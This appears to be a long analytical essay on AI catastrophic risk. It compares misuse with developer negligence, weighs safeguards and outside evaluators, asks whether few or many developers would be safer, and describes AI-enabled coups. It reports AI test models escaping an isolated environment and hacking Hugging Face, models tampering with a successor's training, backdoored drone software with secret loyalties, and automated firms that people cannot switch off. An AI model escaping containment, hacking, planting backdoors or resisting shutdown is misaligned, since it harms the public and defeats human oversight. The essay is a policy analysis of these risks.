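Defenders can use AI too. Brundage and colleagues left open which side would gain more in the long run. They expected governments and large companies to protect themselves first, so the most destructive attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, would be the least likely. Poorer states, small businesses and individuals would remain exposed for longer.

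The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about software. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI often shifts the balance towards defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. For instance, Google added language models to its tools for fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it unusual inputs, and found potential security problems more effectively.

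In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important systems. It expected defenders to benefit more in the long term, because they could use such models to fix flaws before releasing new code, but acknowledged that attackers might have the advantage in the short term. Joyce (2026) was more alarmed, and in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* he called every codebase that people rely on "a liability with a clock on it".

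*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason why defenders might have the advantage in the long term. Software contains so many flaws that attackers and defenders have each found only a small sample of them. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally obvious flaws and each side finds ten. On average, the defender will have fixed only 1% of the flaws the attacker finds. If AI lets the defender find and fix 990 of the 1,000, only about 1% of the attacker's discoveries will still work. The post nevertheless predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because people install patches slowly. It also argues that AI's ability to exploit flaws, as opposed to finding them, mostly helps attackers.

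Slow repair may be the larger problem. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects less important systems to stay unrepaired for years, and warns that a one-time investment in defence won't be enough if attacks keep growing exponentially. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, foresee perhaps a few years of constant hacking before people check and repair software continuously. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports AI-assisted defence but warns that attackers' abilities may grow faster than anyone can distribute protection to everybody. Several of these writers are hopeful about the long run, but a catastrophe could happen during the transition, while hospitals with old computers, for example, may still be vulnerable.

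Defenders could win in software and still lose in biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines almost at once, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to people one at a time while the disease spreads. Amodei worries less about cyberattacks for this reason, and also because they are much less likely to kill as many people as a biological attack. Better air filtration, early detection and faster vaccines could make biological defense easier, and AI may help with all three, but he thinks that for now protection has to come mostly from preventing attacks.

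### Whether anyone would survive to recover

Most conceivable acts of misuse would leave survivors. A virus can't hunt down people on remote islands or plan a way around their isolation, but a hostile superintelligence could do both, so people who fear developer error say that only the catastrophe they fear rules out a second attempt. Marcus (2023), in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, largely concedes the point, although he wants people to think much more about criminals and terrorists. He fears that AI-assisted terrorism could lead to nuclear war or to pathogens worse than covid-19, killing enormous numbers of people but perhaps not ending humanity.

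Amodei offers one possible exception, mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and the enzymes that break down biological material fit only one version. If someone made bacteria from the opposite version, perhaps nothing on Earth could digest them, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that making such bacteria might plausibly become possible within one to a few decades. Amodei stresses how uncertain this is, and says that an AI system would have to be far more capable than today's to discover how to make them much sooner.

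That requirement weakens mirror life as an argument for ranking misuse first, because an AI system capable of designing a new form of life might also be one that nobody could control. Misuse can be the likelier cause of extinction only if AI becomes that powerful while still obeying orders. Amodei assumes this here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to achieve it.

Misuse has a much stronger claim to be the more urgent danger. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" using AI is far more likely to do it first. This is convincing for harms that a person could cause with a fairly weak system, but less so for harms that only a superintelligence could cause, because people could not cause those with earlier systems. Misuse could easily cause a million deaths before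 a rogue AI does, but the case that it would cause extinction first is much weaker.

### The sceptics who want other defences

Leading AI researchers and executives called in a statement for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In response, Lazar and colleagues argued that the greatest dangers of technology had historically come from people who used it to gather wealth and power. They thought the executives were in an excellent position to do this, and that the rules the executives proposed would strengthen that position. They worried about negligent and reckless people as well as malicious ones, so their concern is broader than deliberate misuse.

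Narayanan and Kapoor extend this scepticism to a general account of AI. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased by using tools. They don't expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Marcus similarly observes that one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

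Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to do so or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today could show whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that if AI is the kind of technology they describe, inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy will matter far more than any of the catastrophic risks.

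Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei most sharply over remedies. Amodei wants developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests. He also wants them to run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block help with biological weapons, even though these account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. And he wants the United States to deny advanced chips to autocracies. Narayanan and Kapoor consider refusals too brittle to be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and the text alone doesn't show which. They would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and check orders for biological materials. These measures would also offer some protection against misaligned AI.

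They also reject "nonproliferation", by which they mean keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. They argue that knowledge of how to build these models is already widespread, that states can easily afford to train them, and that defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. They accept that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

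The argument about context works well for phishing, where every step looks innocent, but less well for biological weapons. Amodei says his company's classifiers are meant to stop weeks of detailed coaching rather than the disclosure of a single fact, and a conversation that long reveals much more about what the user is doing. A vaccine researcher might ask some of the same questions, so the classifiers will sometimes block honest work, but that is a reason to give verified researchers special access rather than to abandon safeguards. The claim that ordinary defences against bioterrorism will also work against AI-assisted bioterrorism is doubtful too, because defences that can handle one competent attacker in a decade may not be able to handle a hundred.

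Restricting a model also requires someone to choose who gets it. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object to leaving that choice to the company that built the model, even if it means well. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, thinks restrictions can do damage, and compares them to the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit strong encryption that honest people needed for their security.

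Much of the sceptics' case depends on how capable AI becomes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years, and that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant to the resulting systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that either choice of remedy carries a risk, because releasing open models and encouraging competition would help society cope with normal AI but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

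## The case against dividing the risk into error and misuse

Some writers think that asking whether developer error or deliberate misuse is more dangerous is the wrong question, because the most important causes may come before either one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that people who study misuse concentrate on the malicious user, while those who study accidents concentrate on the engineer or the faulty system. In their view, both groups look at a single agent and the last step before the harm, so they overlook earlier events that may offer more chances to prevent it.

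One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a government could mobilise its army only quickly and completely, or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among uncertain and mostly defensive governments into an enormous war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways made the war worse even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

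AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on each country being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI made it easy to find a country's submarines and missiles, its leaders might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis, even if they didn't want war. The fighting might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe weren't sure how plausible this scenario was, but it would be a clear case of structural risk.

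Competition can also make ordinary mistakes more likely. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. More skilled engineers might have given in to the same pressure.

### Negligence

The AI researcher David Krueger objected to this division in 2023, in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. If AI destroys humanity, he expects that developers will have known about the danger and accepted it under competitive pressure. He argues that "accident" would wrongly suggest that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and "misuse" that a villain intended it. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. He thinks most of the existential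 risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change.

In law, a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and a reckless person notices the risk and takes it anyway. The developers Krueger describes are mostly reckless, but "negligence" can cover both here. It falls between an innocent slip and deliberate misuse, because the developer chooses to take the risk but doesn't want the harm. It is still developer error as defined earlier, and usually an avoidable mistake. One commenter, Seb Farquhar, understood Krueger to mean that negligence might account for most of the probability of an existential catastrophe.

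Several people replied that the old distinction was still useful. Steven Byrnes wanted to distinguish cases where the people who switched on an AI wanted it to kill everyone from cases where it did so against their wishes. He said that newcomers often assume he means deliberate killing, even after he has told them 25 times that he doesn't. Rob Bensinger also distinguished outcomes that developers intended from those they didn't. Bensinger would count it as an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his AI.

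Bensinger also argued against replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Rohin Shah was also replying to Krueger when he remarked that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. He added that "structural" sounds more forgiving than "accident", because it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers leads people to think we only need more careful developers, when the same incentives will push those developers to be less careful too.

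### How much of this is about words

Much of the exchange is about the connotations of the word "accident". Everyone in it accepts that developers could cause a catastrophe they did not want, and nobody claims that their lack of intent would excuse them. Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island", a partial meltdown at an American nuclear power plant, assigned plenty of blame. If everyone said "unintended" instead of "accidental", as Krueger at one point suggested, much of the disagreement would disappear.

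Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if people replaced "accident" with a phrase meaning something that the people running the AI's code had not specifically intended. Krueger said he would, partly because the phrase assumes a single AI run by a single group of people, so the two disagree about causes as well as wording. Byrnes also gave an example that fits neither label, in which two countries at war each tell their AI to win and the AIs wipe out humanity in the crossfire. Each AI does what its generals asked, and neither side has to be a bad actor. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are not a good pair of categories for existential risk, although he still thinks the danger is mainly AI doing things its designers never wanted.

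The two men also drew different practical conclusions. Byrnes wanted researchers to work towards a technical manual for building highly capable AI safely, because he doubted that humanity could put off building it forever. Krueger thought it would be much easier to agree never to build such AI than to agree to build it only once it was safe.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one actor's behaviour can be applied to a race. Suppose five companies are competing, and each has an independent 20% chance of skipping a vital precaution. The chance that at least one skips it is 67%. Making one company perfectly careful lowers that chance only to 59%, while a binding rule that cuts each company's chance to 5% lowers it to 23%. Any company that skips the precaution is negligent, so Shah is right that somebody is to blame, but Krueger is right that reforming one company at a time wouldn't help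 much.

A similar dispute has reached the courts. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He says that talk of rogue AI evokes science fiction, and blames a company culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

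Bonta's legal claims are public nuisance and unfair competition rather than negligence, but foreseeability is central to both his case and Krueger's. No court has yet ruled on whether he is right. OpenAI's reply would not clear the company even if it is true, because a danger the whole industry knows about is foreseeable. The reply does suggest that a judgment against one company would leave most of the problem in place. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers responded to reports of AI agents hacking companies by warning that researchers may be unable to stop their models from "going rogue". Their description, unlike Bonta's, points to unsolved research problems as well as bad management, though both descriptions may be right.

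### Sorting by who is accountable

In *TASRA* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They use a method from safety engineering, in which engineers start with a disaster and work through questions whose answers cover every way it could have happened. Critch and Russell ask whether a unified group created the technology, whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. They call intended harm "weaponization", whether by criminals or by states. If the creators did not foresee the harm, the technology's effects were either bigger or worse than they expected.

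Critch and Russell use the term "willful indifference" for cases where developers foresee harm and accept it for the sake of profit or influence. In their story, a company uses software that automatically tries out changes to its product. Through these trials, the software comes to attract more users by making people create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One employee gets an outside organisation to conduct an audit. The auditors can't make sense of the software, no law requires the company to make it intelligible, and they find no fault.

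Critch and Russell use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases in which no group is primarily accountable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell imagine a version that can't be reversed. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the fastest ones increasingly trade with each other because firms run by humans are too slow. Eventually a network of automated companies can supply all its own needs. It uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on it too heavily to switch it off easily.

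The automated companies in this story learned their goals by copying business leaders, and those goals only roughly match what people need. Better alignment might therefore prevent the disaster or at least slow it down, so the disaster isn't purely a failure of institutions. The story also assumes that governments fail to act for years while the harm becomes visible. That is possible, and Critch and Russell cite the difficulty of regulating the oil industry, but it is a different assumption from a machine suddenly overpowering everyone.

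Their scheme works well for deciding who should answer for a harm. It is less useful for comparing error with misuse, because it classifies harms by what a technology's creators intended and not by what its users did. If a terrorist used a company's chatbot to build a weapon, the case could count as willful indifference if the company saw it coming, or as an unexpected effect if it did not. The terrorist's intention would not affect the classification, because the terrorist did not create the chatbot.

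### One blow or many

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) objects to another assumption, that an existential catastrophe must be a single event. In the "decisive" scenarios that most writers discuss, a superintelligence abruptly destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In her "accumulative" scenario, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

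She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust their governments or each other start to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

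The last step, an attack on the power grids, was misuse, but classifying the whole catastrophe that way leaves out the earlier harms that had weakened society. Those harms came from a mixture of propaganda, commercial decisions and government policy. Without them, the same attack might have caused a week of severe disruption rather than the end of civilisation. Stopping the attackers would have helped, but the next large shock might have had the same effect.

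Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and points out how quickly covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid-19 shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the world can't recover, and it largely did. Connected countries can also send one another food, medicine and engineers. Her argument is therefore more convincing for a catastrophe that kills millions than for an irrecoverable loss, and she allows for this weaker reading.

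She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that the difficulty is a reason to build better monitoring. The two scenarios call for different kinds of monitoring. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI, much like the international effort to limit nuclear weapons. To limit accumulating harms, she wants many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect risks to the whole banking system. She thinks governments can and should do both.

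### Which safeguards work against which causes

What people call a catastrophe matters mainly because the name affects which precautions they take. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of seven safeguards helps against each of five causes. "Slip" means an honest mistake. An insider is anyone at the developer who intends harm, including its head. "Race" means that competition pushes all developers to take risks.

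| Safeguard | Slip | Negligence | Outside attacker | Insider | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | Much | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Incident reporting | Much | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Outside evaluators | Much | Much | Little | Some | Some |
| Security of model weights | Little | Little | Much | Some | Little |
| Limits on access | Little | Little | Much | Some | Little |
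| Liability | Some | Much | Little | Some | Some |
| International agreement | Little | Some | Some | Little | Much |

Securing a model's weights, its trained parameters, makes the model harder to steal but doesn't correct a mistake in its training. Limits on who can use a model likewise do little to stop its developer from misjudging it. Testing can catch such mistakes if it happens early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with the training of its successor. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo tests AI systems and stands to gain from more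 outside testing, but its point about timing is sound.

Liability targets negligence more directly. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. This would remove part of the reward for taking risks. But liability works poorly for the largest losses. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and bankruptcy limits how much a company pays for smaller disasters. Suppose a $20 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so a company that would have to pay for all of it should buy the precaution. If it would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, its own expected loss is only $10 million, and skipping the precaution is cheaper.

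A court can apply the same rules to every company within its reach, but countries have no such authority above them, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted. They quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would hand weapons over to autonomous systems only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. If each side reasons like this, fear that the other will go first can be enough to start a race. International agreements can remove that reason to rush. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an agreement that held off a technology's unintended effects. Such agreements also need some way to check that everyone is complying.

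### Secrecy against scrutiny

Some safeguards make others harder to apply. If few people know how a model works and where its developer keeps it, thieves and malicious insiders have fewer opportunities. But then few people can notice a mistake, and a negligent manager can hide one more easily. Opening the company to outsiders makes mistakes easier to find, but gives spies more people to bribe or hack.

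Developers had to confront this conflict in 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors.

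Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can check the team's conclusions.

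METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information from the public: some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Only the first reason is about safety. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky a model is, which leads to disputes over what to remove.

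Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who evaluates them, and could in principle replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. Staff from four organisations, including METR and Apollo, will examine particular questions, such as whether models try to get around their safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, but many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to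 talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

The limits matter most for finding negligence. An assessor can find a flaw by testing the model, but needs messages and candid interviews to discover that managers knew about the flaw and did nothing. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme as a first step but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own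 safety practices and commitments.

Secrecy and scrutiny conflict less than these restrictions suggest. A thief wants the model's parameters and perhaps its training methods, while an evaluator looking for negligence mainly needs to know the test results, who read them and what happened next. A company can guard its parameters closely and still let outsiders read its incident reports and interview its staff. It would have to accept some risk, because incident reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, but it could delay publishing those details until it had fixed the weaknesses.

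Evaluators whom a company invites can see only what it lets them see, which is one reason to give them a legal right of access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. Anthropic proposed also requiring them to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. A company that only has to report on itself can leave out a warning it ignored, but an auditor with a legal right to see the evidence might find it. A legal duty would also apply to competitors in the same market, so a company that accepted scrutiny would not be giving an advantage to one that refused.

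## Whether few developers or many would be safer

Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in December 2015 partly because they did not want Google alone to control powerful AI. Altman had written to Musk that May that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI development, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They preferred many, because good systems could work together to stop bad ones, as people do.

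The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and can together contain the rest, and he expected the same of a world with many AIs. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) worried more about careless developers than malicious ones. He joked that he would cry tears of joy if "Dr. Evil" managed to use a superintelligent AI, because that would mean somebody had learned to control one. He feared "Dr. Amoral", who has no wish to destroy anything but doesn't worry about losing control. Dr. Amoral would beat his rival, "Dr. Good", in a fair race because she spends years testing her system. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join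 Dr. Good, giving her an advantage. But if she publishes her discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them to switch on a system while she is still testing hers, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

He compared OpenAI's plan to an imaginary effort in the 1920s to stop any one country from monopolising atomic weapons. In his story, scientists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from car parts, but a badly built one blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed.

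Alexander said his argument needed two assumptions, a "hard takeoff" (a fast takeoff) and AI that is hard to control. He agreed that if AI improved slowly and did what its owners wanted, openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. But he didn't think this benefit mattered much, because governments could break up an AI monopoly, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. He also thought that even a world run by Google would be far better than extinction.

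One assumption could be true without the other. Alexander accepted that Dr. Evil would be a real danger if takeoff were fast but AI stayed obedient, and he took this as another reason not to publish. He said little about the case where progress is slow but AI is hard to control, as in Karnofsky's story. Openness could help there, because many outsiders could study the faults of weak systems before anyone built strong ones, but it would also let many careless companies deploy those systems.

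The essay soon reached OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing its science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup."

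Musk later sued OpenAI and complained, as Fortune (2024) reported, that it had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing his "Yup". Sutskever's mention of hardware turned out to be the most important part of the exchange. If building dangerous AI takes an enormous amount of computing power, careless individuals can't do it, and safety depends on how careful the few organisations with enough computers are.

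### The case for few developers

If one uncontrolled system could destroy humanity, each additional developer is another team that might build it, however careful the others are. A small number of developers could also reach agreements more easily. The heads of four companies can meet, agree to postpone a dangerous experiment and monitor one another, but among 40 companies, at least one would probably refuse or cheat. Inspection would be harder too, because the six METR employees who now work inside Anthropic couldn't cover 40 companies, and few other people have their skills.

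In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A merged project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to skip tests. It could also pool the West's computing power and get further ahead of China. That lead might let it pause to work on safety between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think such work would be especially valuable.

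They doubt this would happen. China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to hold the West back by blockading Taiwan, which the West depends on for advanced chips. A huge project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause while they were winning.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably help guard it. But the project would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think that merging projects would probably keep AI away from most thieves, but they are less confident that it would stop China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive.

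### The case for many developers

Having several developers offers some protection against common-cause failure, but only if their models differ. Developers train their models in similar ways, and if the method produces AI with the wrong aims, five companies using it would create five chances of disaster, and no company's models would be a backup for the others.

Competitors are also useful critics because they have the expertise to recognise a rival's unsafe practices and a commercial reason to expose them. Hadshar and Davidson expect some "races to the top", in which companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer products because customers want them. That depends on customers being able to tell which system is safer.

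A careful developer might make the others safer. If one company finds an affordable way to keep a powerful system under control, its rivals can no longer claim it's impossible, and governments can require them to do the same. With only one developer, everyone depends on that developer being careful. But the careful company would have to find the solution before a careless rival caused a catastrophe, and then share it even if it were a valuable trade secret.

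Having several developers would also make it harder for any one of them to dominate. Each would have rivals with comparable AI and would have to sell its best models quickly and cheaply to keep its customers, so the rest of the world would have good AI too. A government could try to get the same result from a single project by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider this much less reliable. A company with competitors loses money to them if it stops selling to the public, whereas a monopoly could drop the policy once it was powerful enough.

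Overall, they think nobody should be confident that merging projects into one would be good, and their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This guess relies on their belief that governments could regulate away much of the harm from racing between Western companies. People who doubt that, or who think each extra team adds a substantial risk of extinction, could accept nearly all of their analysis and still prefer one project. The analysis also compares one project with several, so it gives little support to having 50. A handful of capable rivals can already criticise and balance one another, and each further developer adds less of this benefit but is still another team that could blunder.

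### How insiders could seize power

OpenAI's founders came to worry about dictatorship within their own organisation. In September 2017 they were discussing who should control it. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* quotes Sutskever calling this the "highest stakes conversation" he and his co-founder Greg Brockman had ever taken part in. Sutskever reminded Musk of Musk's own fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Sutskever and Brockman also told Musk that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator". Musk told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

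Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how such a seizure of power might work in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They focus on three things AI could change: whether a ruler still needs other people's cooperation, whom the AI systems obey, and who has access to the most capable ones.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this restrains a government. If it mistreats its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot. A government with AI-controlled weapons and automated surveillance would depend much less on people who could refuse, and might be able to predict a protest and stop it before it had any effect.

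Whom an automated army obeys matters a great deal. A head of state could openly commission systems that follow his instructions regardless of the law. A developer could also build in a secret loyalty. For example, an executive at a company that supplies an army's drone software could have it trained to obey the officers except when it receives a certain phrase from him. The army could test the drones for months without finding the backdoor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists such backdoors, cyberattacks and political subversion among the ways to take over an automated army.

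Exclusive access matters because developers can use a system internally before anyone else has it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of a company's next AI system and gradually uses it to gain power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot. In this scenario, AI systems could do most of the planning, hacking and persuading, so the executive would need to trust only a few people.

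Having more developers helps against some of these dangers but not others. It makes exclusive access harder to keep, since a rival will soon have a similar system. It also leaves more outside experts who could find a secret loyalty. But it does little to preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders. A president who wants to replace soldiers with machines can buy the systems from any of several companies, and competition may lower the price. That danger calls for laws on what armed forces may automate and whose orders the machines must reject.

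An insider attempting a coup also needs AI that follows his orders. If the system is misaligned, he may lose control of it and hand it power, because he will have given it weapons and removed the people who could have stopped it. Better alignment would therefore make a successful coup more likely, unless someone also restricts whose orders the AI obeys.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and an AI company has no army. It would have to subvert an existing one, work with people in government or build up its power more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by patenting inventions on a huge scale or by shaping national and international rules in its favour. This would be harder to recognise than a military coup, but courts and parliaments would have more time to respond.

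### Whether to restrict access

By 2026, some people wanted to keep certain existing AI systems from the public altogether. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard who writes that he speaks for neither, argued against this in July in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He observes that some dangers call for more control over AI and others for wider distribution, so a measure against one can make another worse. He is particularly worried about concentration of power, so he opposes safety measures that reduce competition between developers or reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few", and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

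People who would restrict the best models to their developers and national security agencies often say that the models aren't safe enough for the public. Barak replies that training the next model and defending a country are the riskiest uses. If a system is reliable enough for those, he thinks its developer should be able to make it safe enough to sell. He adds that faults can go unnoticed in a closed setting, while millions of users and independent researchers would probably find them.

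This is a good argument about error. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the public could use them, so keeping a model private would not prevent that kind of error. The argument is weaker on misuse, because a laboratory can vet a few hundred employees but not a billion customers. Barak proposes monitoring for misuse as well as refusing dangerous requests. A North Korean intelligence officer loses nothing if an American model refuses his request, but he may not make it if doing so could expose his whole operation. Monitoring should deter spies better than it deters a terrorist who expects to die. It works only on a model that runs on the company's computers, since nobody can monitor a downloaded copy.

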